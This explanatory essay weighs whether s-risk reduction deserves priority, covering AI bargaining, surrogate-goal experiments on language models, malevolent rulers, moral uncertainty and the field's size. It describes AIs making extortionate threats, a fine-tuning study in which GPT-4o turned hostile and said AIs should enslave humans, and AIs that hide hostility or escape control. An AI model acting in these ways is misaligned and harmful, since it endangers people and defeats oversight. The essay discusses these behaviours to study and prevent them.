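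Suppose one AI threatens to torture a million simulated minds unless another AI hands over some galaxies. Torture uses resources, so the first AI prefers that the other give in. If the other refuses, the first may carry out the threat anyway so that future targets take its threats seriously.

Making a threat is profitable if

> (chance the target gives in) × (gain) is greater than (chance it refuses) × (cost of carrying out the threat).

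If the first AI values the galaxies at 10 units and loses 1 unit by carrying out the torture, it gains on average from making the threat as long as the target gives in more than one time in eleven. An AI could therefore make such threats even if nine out of ten fail, and each failure could lead to torture.

Bargaining can also fail when neither side starts with a threat. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 galaxies. Each could reasonably claim 60, one because it arrived first and the other because it has the larger population. If both have already committed to accepting nothing less, they fight, although a 60–40 split in either direction would have been better for both than a war.

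Another cause is that one side can't make a believable promise. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, one of its authors described a state that expects its rival to grow stronger. The rival may offer a fair settlement now, but nothing will stop it from demanding more later, so the weakening state may prefer to attack while it still has a chance. This can happen even if both sides know all the facts and could divide what they are fighting over.

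Lukas Gloor worried especially about AIs with little to lose. To an AI that values only paperclips, a flourishing human civilisation and an empty universe are about equally worthless, since neither contains paperclips, so it has little reason to avoid bargaining tactics that might destroy everything.

The agenda covers many possible remedies, including studying whether power will be concentrated in one AI or spread across several, finding ways for AIs to make credible commitments, and testing bargaining methods on current systems. Credibility can also do harm, because AIs that can inspect one another's code can believe one another's threats as well as promises.

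A wider field called cooperative AI now studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and it has its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. People can support this research without caring especially about s-risks, since failed negotiations are harmful on almost any view.

### Surrogate goals

One of the most developed proposals is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what people care about. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two business rivals, Alice and Bob. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has handed his decisions to an AI agent, so he makes the agent treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending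 it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn her money instead. If the agent refuses to leave the market and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the market is worth $200 to each of them, the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and his agent gives in 60% of the time. Bob's expected loss is $520 without a surrogate goal (0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $1,000) and $120 with one. Alice's expected gain is $80 in both cases, because she wins the market just as often and risks the same $100.

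Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist the arrangement, but she might resist if Bob's agent committed itself to ignoring all threats. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong his bargaining position is. He would need to if he offered Alice money to leave him alone.

But Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about advertisements, but this might backfire if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal or ignored it.

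In an s-risk, the advertisements might correspond to the torture of simulated minds, and the burned money to a harmless waste of energy. A classical utilitarian gains as much as anyone else from replacing the first threat with the second. The same method would deflect threats to destroy happy worlds, which matter just as much on a symmetric view. But surrogate goals don't stop extortion, so Alice is still as likely to get the market, or the galaxies, even if she would use them to do something terrible.

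Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments with surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in one version and to burn its own money in the other. They wanted a model to give in equally often in both versions. They also tested pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, which a sensible agent should ignore.

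They compared three main methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning (further training on examples), with 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. In the third, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one in a new conversation, then responded to it in another conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals, since mentioning them might influence its decision.

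Fine-tuning and the three-step method both made the responses match closely, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behavior by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%, and the simple prompt by more than 10% when the model answered without reasoning first. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused to rewrite many of the threats.

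The experiments showed that developers can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike without changing much else, which is encouraging for one narrow part of the problem. But they included only the target of each threat, so they didn't test whether another AI would believe the surrogate goal was real or choose to threaten it. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. How an AI should respond to a threat to burn money would be much less clear if it could also retaliate, call for help or launch its own advertising campaign.

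Some models also needed special instructions to bargain plausibly. In early tests, some never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied another case in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their agents are computer programs that can read one another's code and renegotiate. The programs first bargain as they otherwise would, and if the result is wasteful, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

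In the example of the 100 galaxies, suppose the only efficient outcomes are a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, while war is worth −50 to each side. Each AI gets at least 40 galaxies in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate at least far enough to secure that much. Both AIs then get at least 40 instead of −50, without having to agree on which split is fair.

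### Would AIs avoid conflict without help?

If rational agents prefer to renegotiate, a superintelligent AI might discover this for itself. Every side loses from a war, so capable AIs have good reason to find ways to avoid it. An AI that follows its users' wishes could also ask them before taking a dangerous risk. Research on preventing conflict might then add nothing to what AIs would achieve on their own.

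One reason to doubt this is that an AI might make commitments early in a competition, before it has worked out better ways to bargain, and be unable to take them back. It may also learn to negotiate from the judgements of people who have little idea how AIs should handle threats. Making an AI follow its users' wishes doesn't help much if those users instruct it to make a disastrous demand.

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a conflict between AIs causes an outcome with a badness of 100, and surrogate goals would prevent half of these conflicts if developers adopted them. If one year of research raises the chance of adoption by one in 10,000, it lowers the probability of that outcome by 0.5% × 0.5 × 0.0001, or 0.25 millionths, which is worth 25 millionths of a unit. In the earlier invented example, a year of work on extinction was worth 10 millionths, so a classical utilitarian should work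 on surrogate goals.

But if AIs would solve the problem themselves in 90% of these cases, the year of research is worth only 2.5 millionths, and work on extinction does four times as much good. The decision can therefore depend on what AIs would do by default, even if everyone agrees on the moral values and the probability of conflict.

There is some evidence that other researchers wouldn't have done this particular work. About six years passed between Baumann's proposal and the first experiments, and the Center on Long-Term Risk funded both one author's work on the experiments and part of the computing costs.

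### Malevolent leaders

Daniel considered malice a very small part of the problem, but Althaus and Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent people deserve more attention. They focused on people who combine traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They believed dictators with such traits, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, had been involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history.

These traits tend to occur together, and DiGiovanni observes that people who want to cause suffering may therefore also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. If 1% of people were highly malevolent, and each were ten times as likely as anyone else to become a national leader, about 9% of leaders would be highly malevolent. Advanced AI could make such a leader much more dangerous by removing the need for loyal soldiers and officials, and perhaps by keeping the regime in power indefinitely.

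Retribution, like sadism, is a motive to worry about. Many people who would never hurt an innocent person believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when the punishment deters nobody. DiGiovanni points out that this belief appears throughout history and may well persist. A ruler who could punish digital copies of his enemies forever might have considerable public support.

Althaus and Baumann suggested developing tests of malevolence that are hard to fake, which could help screen candidates for very powerful positions. They also considered selecting against psychopathic and sadistic traits if people ever use genetic technology to create more intelligent humans, but warned that such measures could have serious unintended consequences. DiGiovanni adds that AI companies could protect their systems against theft and make sure no single employee or executive can take control of them.

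He suggests that stopping malevolent people may be easier than influencing an AI, because people's behavior is easier to predict. Stopping them also has obvious benefits on a symmetric view, because it protects happiness as well as reducing suffering. A malevolent ruler could start a war, end democracy or ruin an otherwise excellent future. Many people already work on computer security and on checks and balances in government for the same reason, so a classical utilitarian who wants to add something new should probably look at neglected measures, such as hard-to-fake tests for malevolence.

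### Cruelty and spite in AI models

An AI might also become cruel during training. Language models learn from text written by people, which contains plenty of revenge and hatred. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed what DiGiovanni describes as vengeful tendencies.

Competition can also favour spite, the willingness to accept a loss to harm someone else. Suppose developers run two AIs against each other and keep whichever scores higher. An AI that gives up one point to take three from its rival improves its relative score by two. If this happens often enough, training will favour AIs that harm others, although no one intended it. Developers could reduce the danger by rewarding an AI's own score instead of its lead over a rival.

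A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues showed how a model can become hostile by accident. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and some answers recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, which suggests that the model had learned from the assistant's apparent bad intentions.

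Researchers at OpenAI later found that they could largely reverse this kind of change by training a model on a few hundred good examples. But developers have to notice the problem first, and a more capable AI might be able to hide its hostility.

Hostile answers don't necessarily reflect a stable desire to make others suffer. Many of the answers in Betley's experiment were about power or gave dangerous advice, and the model had no opportunity to act on them. But the experiment makes it harder to assume that an AI will be either helpful or indifferent. Classical utilitarians have good reason to care, since by their standards an AI that wants suffering is much worse than one that wants paperclips.

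Ordinary safety researchers would probably do most of this work anyway, because companies don't want to sell hostile chatbots. One of Betley's co-authors worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but most did not. People concerned about s-risks could add tests for traits that rarely show up in ordinary use, for example by giving a model repeated chances to hurt a rival in ways that also leave the model worse off.

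### Solving only part of the problem

These proposals fit DiGiovanni's argument that preventing mass suffering may require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI. A developer who doesn't know how to give an AI good goals might still be able to remove its spite or give it a surrogate goal.

The partial solution has to work when the complete one fails. An AI that ignores its training and pursues paperclips may also ignore the part of its training that gave it a surrogate goal. If there is a 10% chance that developers lose control of an AI, and a surrogate goal survives in only a fifth of those cases, it provides protection in 2% of all cases. Measures that change simple tendencies may survive more often than measures that require an AI to understand a complicated instruction, but nobody has been able to test this on an AI that has escaped control.

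Even complete control wouldn't prevent suffering that an AI's owners are willing to tolerate, as in Tomasik's example of worker programs.

### Predicting far enough ahead

Gloor was more doubtful than DiGiovanni that anyone could predict the effects of s-risk work. He recalled in 2023 that he and his colleagues had begun with a kind of outcome that would be terrible by their values and then looked for ways it might happen. People usually start from a problem they can see, which gives them some idea of how to fix it, but they may have no such idea when they start from the worst imaginable outcome.

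To prevent an s-risk, researchers may have to predict what happens after AI has transformed the world. The best human forecasters have no record of success with questions that distant. Gloor thought the reasons to expect that anyone could make such predictions were only fragile.

His answer was to focus on the agents who will shape the future. People who can't predict a chess champion's moves can still predict that she will try to win. Similarly, an AI with stable goals will pursue them in many situations its designers never imagined. If researchers can influence the goals of powerful AIs, they don't have to predict every event that follows.

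DiGiovanni makes a similar argument about lock-in. Action now can affect the distant future if it changes something that isn't inevitable and that then persists for a very long time. An AI that gains power and protects its goals from interference would meet both conditions. Researchers would then need to predict only the development of that AI, which might be years away instead of millennia.

This makes the task easier, but several things still have to go right. Developers replace their models frequently, so a safeguard in today's AI matters only if they carry it over to later models. Researchers also have to know which traits make suffering more likely. Removing an AI's desire for revenge seems safe enough, but making it care more about digital minds could lead it to create vast numbers of them, some with miserable lives.

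Gloor conceded that it might be too early for much of this work, because nobody knew how the most important AIs would operate. He thought specialists in AI alignment were better suited to it than the people who had worked on s-risks, most of whom had studied philosophy and strategy more closely than machine learning. He didn't expect these specialists to change careers, but he wanted them to watch for opportunities as the technology became clearer. A classical utilitarian could agree to this without putting s-risks first, even if work on preventing extinction is usually more valuable.

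### The mixed effects of better alignment

Alignment research may prevent some s-risks, since an uncontrolled AI could run suffering simulations or start a war. But Gloor pointed out that as researchers get better at giving AIs human values, fewer failures will involve AIs with unrelated goals and more will be near misses, where the AI's values are almost right. Better alignment could also help a malevolent ruler, who needs an AI that obeys him.

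Suppose that without extra alignment research there is a 50% chance of success, worth +100, a 1% chance of a near miss, worth −100, and a 49% chance of an indifferent AI, worth 0. Extra research raises the chance of success to 58% and the chance of a near miss to 3%. The expected value rises from 49 to 55, so a classical utilitarian should support the research. If suffering counts more than four times as much as happiness, the research lowers the expected value.

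The classical utilitarian should also want somebody to work on the near misses. Turning two thirds of them into harmless failures would add another 2 units, a third of what the alignment research achieved. This work might be a good use of time if few others were doing it.

These numbers may also overstate how common near misses are. An AI has to come close to human values before it can narrowly miss them, so people who think alignment is almost hopeless have less reason to worry about near misses. Some kinds of alignment research also don't involve teaching an AI human values. Gloor thought an AI limited to one narrow technical task would pose quite different s-risks from one trained to understand everything people want.

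He couldn't tell whether more alignment research would raise or lower s-risks overall, partly because companies will try to align their AIs whether or not altruists help. He didn't think the answer mattered very much. The good and bad effects partly cancel out, so targeted measures should have a larger effect. People can also support alignment research while using those measures to limit its dangers.

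The Center for Reducing Suffering is more sceptical about working on AI. It agrees that progress on alignment could increase some risks, and adds that laws and international agreements are hard to enforce and may have unintended effects. Even if AI matters enormously, it is unclear what people who want to reduce suffering should do about it.

### Does the focus change the technical work?

When the Center on Long-Term Risk posted its agenda on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals from other concerns about AI. The Center replied that this focus definitely changed which problems came first, and made people more alert to dangers such as near misses. But the author had tried to choose topics that would also be valuable to people without that focus.

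Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, saw few plausible routes to s-risks, because an AI without morals would have no particular reason to want humans to suffer. Conflict and threats seemed to him the most likely routes, so he thought the agenda made sense for people who consider s-risks far more important than extinction. For people who consider s-risks only somewhat worse than extinction, he expected other technical research to do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed both more likely and easier to prevent with technical work.

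A classical utilitarian belongs in Shah's second group unless s-risks are in fact much larger than extinction risk. Shah's argument doesn't depend on giving happiness extra weight, and it seriously challenges the claim that s-risk work is unusually tractable. However, it rests on his judgement of how likely conflict is and how much technical work could do about it, neither of which anyone had measured.

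Another reader objected that some of the research would also help with ordinary safety. For example, many plans for controlling AI rely on human supervisors, who need to know when they can trust an AI's promises. Shah still wouldn't recommend the agenda to most safety researchers, but he revised his comment to say that it might be quite important for strategy research.

A different objection was that Shah had considered only futures in which someone sets out to create suffering. If an interstellar civilisation used 0.01% of its resources for realistic simulations full of suffering minds, the total would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The reader who raised this objection thought such suffering might be unusually easy to prevent, because most people would weakly oppose it and few would fight to keep it, so a small group that cared strongly might get its way.

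This could appeal to a classical utilitarian even though the suffering would barely affect the total value of the future. If the rest of the civilisation's resources produced happiness of equal intensity, removing the suffering would add about one ten-thousandth of the value of a perfect future. A hundred people could add as much in a year if each lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. A campaign that was certain to succeed would therefore be worthwhile if it took less than a hundred person-years of work. A campaign today is much less likely to succeed because it would have to influence a civilisation that may never exist, and the amount of work it would justify falls in proportion.

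## From 2018: moral uncertainty and cooperation with suffering-focused people

Someone who finds classical utilitarianism convincing may still think there is some chance that suffering deserves extra weight. This moral uncertainty (not knowing which ethical view is correct) could be a reason to work on s-risks. A classical utilitarian with no such doubts may still want to get along with suffering-focused people, who often work on the same problems and share the same funders, and that could also be a reason.

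### Two ways to act on several theories

The simplest policy is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a person who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is correct and 10% sure of egoism. If the 90% is split equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets only 9%, so a person following the policy would act as an egoist.

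One alternative treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. You multiply the value each theory gives an option by your credence in that theory (how confident you are that it is true), add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. A theory can then determine the choice even if another is more probable, provided that much more is at stake according to the less probable theory. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare this to locking a bicycle even though theft is unlikely on any given day, because losing the bicycle would be much worse than the small effort of locking it.

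The other is a moral parliament, an idea that Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises before voting. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make a deal with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

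### Eighty percent and twenty percent

Suppose a donor has 80% credence in classical utilitarianism and 20% in a view on which suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. She can pay for 100 years of research. As in the first invented example, if humanity survives, the future is worth 10 on average on the classical view and −8 on the suffering-focused view, and the terrible outcome has a badness of 100 and 1,000 respectively. A year of work on preventing extinction lowers its probability by one in a million, and a year of work on s-risks lowers the probability of the terrible outcome by one in 20 million.

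In millionths of a unit, one year of work is then worth:

| Work on | Classical utilitarianism (80%) | Suffering-focused view (20%) | Expected value if a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views | Expected value if a unit of suffering is worth the same on both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 | −8 | 6.4 | 7.84 |
| S-risks | 5 | 50 | 14 | 5 |

The last two columns differ because the suffering-focused view fixes only the ratio between the weights of suffering and happiness. Its supporters might care about happiness as much as a classical utilitarian does and about suffering ten times as much. Or they might care about suffering as much as a classical utilitarian does and about happiness a tenth as much, in which case −8 and 50 become −0.8 and 5. The donor should spend all 100 years on s-risks under the first scale and none under the second.

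In the parliament, classical utilitarianism has 80 delegates and the suffering-focused view has 20. Without a deal, they face an 80% chance that all the money goes to extinction work and a 20% chance that it all goes to s-risk work. Splitting the money 80–20 gives each side the same expected value as that lottery: 900 by the classical utilitarians' figures and 360 by the suffering-focused delegates' figures. But if the early years of work on each problem do the most good, both sides prefer the split. The parliament would therefore give s-risk work about 20 years.

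It might do better with a compromise. Suppose a year of AI alignment research that takes special care to avoid near misses is worth 9.2 to the classical utilitarians and 20 to the suffering-focused delegates. Spending all 100 years on it is worth 920 and 2,000 respectively, so both sides prefer it to the split. But its expected value is 11.36 per year on the first scale and 7.76 on the second, slightly below the best option on each. The expected-value method recommends it only on some scales between these two. Newberry and Ord think this tendency to favour extreme options over compromises is a weakness of the method.

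A donor with 100% credence in classical utilitarianism would spend everything on preventing extinction under either method, because that work scores 10 on this view and s-risk work scores 5. All of the extra support for s-risk work in this example comes from the other 20% of the donor's credence.

### How a common scale lets one view dominate

On the scale where happiness counts equally, a credence of about 8% in the suffering-focused view is enough to move the whole budget to s-risks. If that view gave suffering a thousand times as much weight as happiness, a credence of less than 0.1% would be enough. If it held that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering, any credence above zero might be enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Such a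 theory could determine your decisions even if you thought it almost certainly false.

The same thing can happen in favour of survival. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with the view that only people who already exist matter. They suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Together, they would lose as much wellbeing as seven million lives contain. On the total view, the sacrifice would also save an expected 700 million future lives, so the net gain would be 99 times the loss. A person should then make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the other view.

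Greaves and Ord conclude that, as the number of possible future people grows, the total view outweighs most of its rivals. The exceptions are views on which the stakes also grow without limit, and they doubt that any serious rival they left out meets this condition. But Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that the stakes are also unbounded on views that treat happiness and suffering asymmetrically, because a larger future can contain more suffering as well as more happiness. A classical utilitarian who relies on huge stakes to overrule people who care only about the present must therefore accept the same argument for suffering-focused views.

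The choice of scale also matters for much simpler comparisons. Greaves and Ord describe a population of four people with an average wellbeing of 50 and another of sixteen people with an average of 25. The total view prefers the larger population by 200 points, and the average view prefers the smaller one by 25. If someone gives each view half their credence, the larger population comes out better. But multiplying the average view's numbers by a million reverses the result, and nothing in the average view itself rules out that rescaling.

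Some philosophers try to fix the scale by treating theories equally, for example by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every theory. If the donor does this for her two options, she always follows the theory in which she has more credence, and she funds only extinction work. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that nobody can go straight from moral uncertainty to a practical conclusion, partly because there are many reasonable ways to compare theories. Anyone who says that moral uncertainty requires a classical utilitarian to put s-risks first has chosen one of these ways, and that choice can matter as much as the exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

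A parliament doesn't need a common scale, since a theory's influence depends only on credence. But its decisions can fail to reflect how much an issue matters to a minority. The suffering-focused delegates might gladly lose ten minor votes to win one about near misses, but they can make that trade only if the parliament considers all eleven together. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that settled every decision of a lifetime at once would solve this problem but would give little practical guidance. A parliament that makes decisions separately can also end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

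### Do most views agree about severe suffering?

DiGiovanni gives a reason to favour s-risk work that doesn't depend on exact credences. Most moral views imply that people should prevent severe suffering, but they differ on what makes a future good. On some views it is happiness, on others it is achievement, freedom or justice, and on some there is no benefit in creating new people however well their lives go. Preventing s-risks could therefore be the best choice under moral uncertainty even if it isn't the top priority on most views, including one's own.

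In the donor's table, s-risk work is good on both views, whereas extinction work does harm on one. If she mainly wants to avoid doing harm on any view she takes seriously, she should fund s-risk work. But on classical utilitarianism, every year moved from extinction to s-risks loses half its value. Even if both views agree that a project does good, they can disagree about how much good it does and how much of something else to give up for it.

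People also widely agree that a disaster that killed everyone alive would be terrible. Gloor observed in 2018 that preventing extinction matters to people who care about themselves, their families or their communities, not only to people who want a vast future. The case for robustness is stronger when the alternative is creating a larger population, which many views don't value at all, than when it is preventing eight billion deaths.

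Classical utilitarians already count severe suffering as bad, and the 5 in the table includes this. The fact that other views agree gives a further reason to prevent it only to someone who gives those views some credence.

### Keeping options open

The argument that survival keeps options open also applies to moral uncertainty. MacAskill has argued that people who survive can keep studying ethics and may discover priorities that nobody has thought of. By this argument, someone whose best guess today is to work on s-risks should work on preventing extinction first, because a temporary mistake does less harm than losing the chance to learn.

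DiGiovanni replies that futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which ordinary human values no longer guide what happens. An AI that permanently takes power from humans might cause astronomical suffering, and nobody could then act on anything they learned about ethics. People could also lose this ability without an AI takeover. If they settle distant stars before thinking carefully together about their values, the distances may prevent them from coordinating afterwards.

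Gloor's earlier objection, that the people most likely to have this option need it least, applies here too. A forum post titled *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes him. Gloor was replying to the claim that even a 1% to 20% credence in views like classical utilitarianism makes preventing extinction a top priority because it keeps options open. He thought the argument became highly relevant once that credence was reasonably large, which it is for the donor. He also noted that if many people come to value happy lives after long reflection, the future will probably contain more happy lives.

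Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 30% chance that people reflect carefully and remain able to act on their conclusions. Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point then adds 0.3 points to the probability of such a future. Lowering the probability of a permanent AI dictatorship by one point could add up to a full point, if such a future replaces the dictatorship.

This is a good reason to prevent lock-in, but it applies equally to a permanent state of mild contentment, which also stops people from acting on better values. The value of keeping options open is therefore not a reason to prioritize s-risks over other kinds of lock-in, nor does MacAskill's argument support focusing on extinction specifically.

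### Gloor's mix of projects

People who are certain of their values can still gain by working with others. In 2018, Gloor proposed that effective altruists as a group support a mix of projects that reflects both sides' values. Most of the projects would be ones that both sides consider valuable, and few would harm one side unless they benefited the other much more. His main candidates were AI strategy and AI safety research that guards against especially bad failures. He also suggested international cooperation, better decision-making in institutions and more concern for the suffering of non-human minds.

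How people reduce an s-risk matters for this kind of cooperation. Almost everyone would support helping a minority who suffer greatly in a flourishing civilisation, but very few would support preventing the whole civilisation from existing to avoid that suffering.

Gloor accepted that preventing pandemics and nuclear war might be unhelpful or even harmful from a purely suffering-focused view, since survivors could settle space. He still considered this work part of a fair compromise because so many people care about it. In return, he wanted some targeted work on s-risks to offset the expected harm.

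Both sides can gain from cooperating, according to the donor's figures. Suppose a group of classical utilitarians works on extinction and a suffering-focused group works on s-risks. If the utilitarians move ten years of work to the careful alignment research, they lose 8 by their own values and the other group gains 280 by its values. If the suffering-focused group moves five years of work in exchange, it loses 150 and the utilitarians gain 21. Overall, the utilitarians gain 13 and the suffering-focused group gains 130.

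The utilitarians can make this trade without giving suffering any extra weight. But they gain only because the other group exists, does its part, and wouldn't have moved those five years anyway. If everyone were a classical utilitarian, nobody would offer the trade. The trade also moves only part of each group's work, so it doesn't show that utilitarians should put s-risks first.

In 2023 Gloor gave further reasons for people without suffering-focused values to pay some attention to s-risks. One was uncertainty about what they would value after more reflection. Another was a simple rule of cooperation, that people should greatly benefit others' values when doing so barely sets back their own. Some people follow such a rule because they expect others to return the favour, and some because they think it is decent. A classical utilitarian can accept the first motive without changing the theory,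 but accepting the second means adding a principle of fairness.

### A duty of precaution

Gloor also compared people who want a vast, flourishing future to parents who want many children. Such parents have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions so that none of their children will be predictably unhappy. He argued that people who want to fill the universe with good lives should likewise take reasonable precautions against accidentally causing s-risks.

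The argument relies on dividing ethics into two parts. One covers the goals people choose for themselves, which for an altruist may include creating as many happy lives as possible. The other covers how to treat people with different goals, and Gloor suggested that preventing s-risks might belong there. If so, you could have a duty to avoid causing mass suffering even if your own goals gave it no special priority. DiGiovanni describes a similar responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for beings who receive none of the benefits.

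A strict classical utilitarian doesn't recognise this second part. On their view, the parents' decision depends on the expected happiness and suffering of all their possible children, and failing to have a happy child is also a loss. The parents should therefore not take a precaution that reduces expected happiness more than it reduces expected suffering. Most people would judge the parents differently. That may be a good reason to doubt classical utilitarianism, but the extra weight on suffering then comes from a duty outside the theory.

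Even people who accept the duty need not put s-risks first. Parents can take precautions without devoting most of their lives to preventing unhappy childhoods. Similarly, an AI company that hopes to bring about a wonderful future might have a duty to do some research on near misses and conflict between AIs, but could still spend most of its safety budget on something else. The duty is also strongest for people whose own actions could cause the suffering. It is weaker for someone who works on pandemics, unless helping humanity survive makes them partly responsible for whatever humanity does later.

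### Looking for shared aims

Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, suggests organising the work around aims that people with many different values already support. He uses Althaus and Gloor's lottery to point out that reducing s-risks raises the average value of the tickets humanity already holds. People can want this even if they disagree about whether to buy more tickets.

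Since nobody can list every way an s-risk might happen, Ajantaival recommends looking for conditions that make many s-risks more likely. Doctors do something similar when they recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. His list of risk factors includes narrow moral concern, fanaticism, incentives to ignore harm, and vengeful or sadistic tendencies among powerful people. He expects the worst outcomes where several factors coincide, for example where a vengeful ruler controls advanced technology during a war. Keeping all the factors fairly low could therefore be more useful than eliminating one.

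He would turn these factors into positive goals, such as wider moral concern, cooperative norms for new technologies and better reasoning in institutions. Progress towards such goals is easier to measure than a change in the probability of an s-risk, and building something motivates people more than preventing a disaster that may never happen. Cooperation is also easier, because the same goals can help with extinction risk and with suffering today.

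Ajantaival acknowledges that trade-offs remain. He says that virtually all views value reducing s-risks if all else is equal, but a year spent on s-risks can't be spent on something else. Broad support for a project doesn't change the break-even condition from the first section.

Broad support also makes an aim less neglected. DiGiovanni's example is political polarization, which many people already try to reduce because they want governments to work better. A classical utilitarian could welcome everything on Ajantaival's list and still find that one more person working on the most popular items would achieve little.

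## From 2022: how neglected the work is, and what neglect is worth

In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. It rated the problem "sometimes recommended" because it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), it placed s-risks among issues that were still speculative but could become critical as AI develops.

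A field this small might offer unusually good opportunities. It might also be small because there is little useful work to do.

### People and money

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the larger of the two key organisations 80,000 Hours names in the field, has shrunk. It had 17 employees in 2024, according to its entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales (*Center on Long-Term Risk*). By November 2026, its *Team* page listed nine staff, six of them researchers, and four research affiliates. Its planned spending fell by about a third, from £2.26 million in the middle estimate of *CLR Budget 2024* to £1.5 million (about $2 million) in its *2025 Budget*. Neither figure includes its grantmaking fund.

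The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) had seven people at the end of 2025. Tobias Baumann, one of its founders, estimated that this equalled about five full-time jobs, since many worked part-time. The organisation had usually spent about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. One reader remarked that its budget would be a single salary at some organisations. Baumann replied that pay was moderate and that he didn't need a regular salary himself.

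Together, the two organisations have the equivalent of about 14 full-time staff and spend roughly $2.2 million a year. Some people work on s-risks elsewhere, so the staff figure is consistent with the estimate of fewer than 50 people.

AI safety is much larger. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. It gives an upper limit of 10,000 for all work on reducing risks from AI. The forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. These counts are rough. A commenter whose employer accounted for 25 people in the post's total thought that only about a quarter of them worked on relevant questions.

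The gap in money is at least as wide. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview, one of several funders it covers, directed more than $60 million in 2025. That is over 25 times the combined budgets of the two s-risk organisations.

But some spending addresses the causes of s-risks without being labelled as s-risk work. The nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in 2025, according to its EA Forum entry. It works on conflict involving AI, misuse of AI by malevolent people, and the welfare of AIs, and it has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. If all its grants counted as spending on s-risks, the field would have more than ten times the money that the two organisations' budgets suggest. Macroscopic Ventures is also growing, and its listing on Idealist gives a figure of up to $100 million a year for grants and investments, although this includes animal welfare and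 other causes.

### What one more person is worth

80,000 Hours defines solvability as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. If this share stays the same at every doubling, growing from 50 people to 100 achieves as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes 50 new people instead of 1,000.

For one additional person, the rule becomes:

> value of one more person ≈ 1.44 × scale × solvability ÷ current number of people

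The 1.44 appears because a 1% increase in effort is about 1.44% of a doubling. It cancels out when we compare two problems.

If two problems have the same scale and solvability, adding one person to a field of 50 does 20 times as much good as adding one to a field of 1,000. If the smaller field's problem had only a twentieth of the scale, an extra person would do equal good in either field, other things equal.

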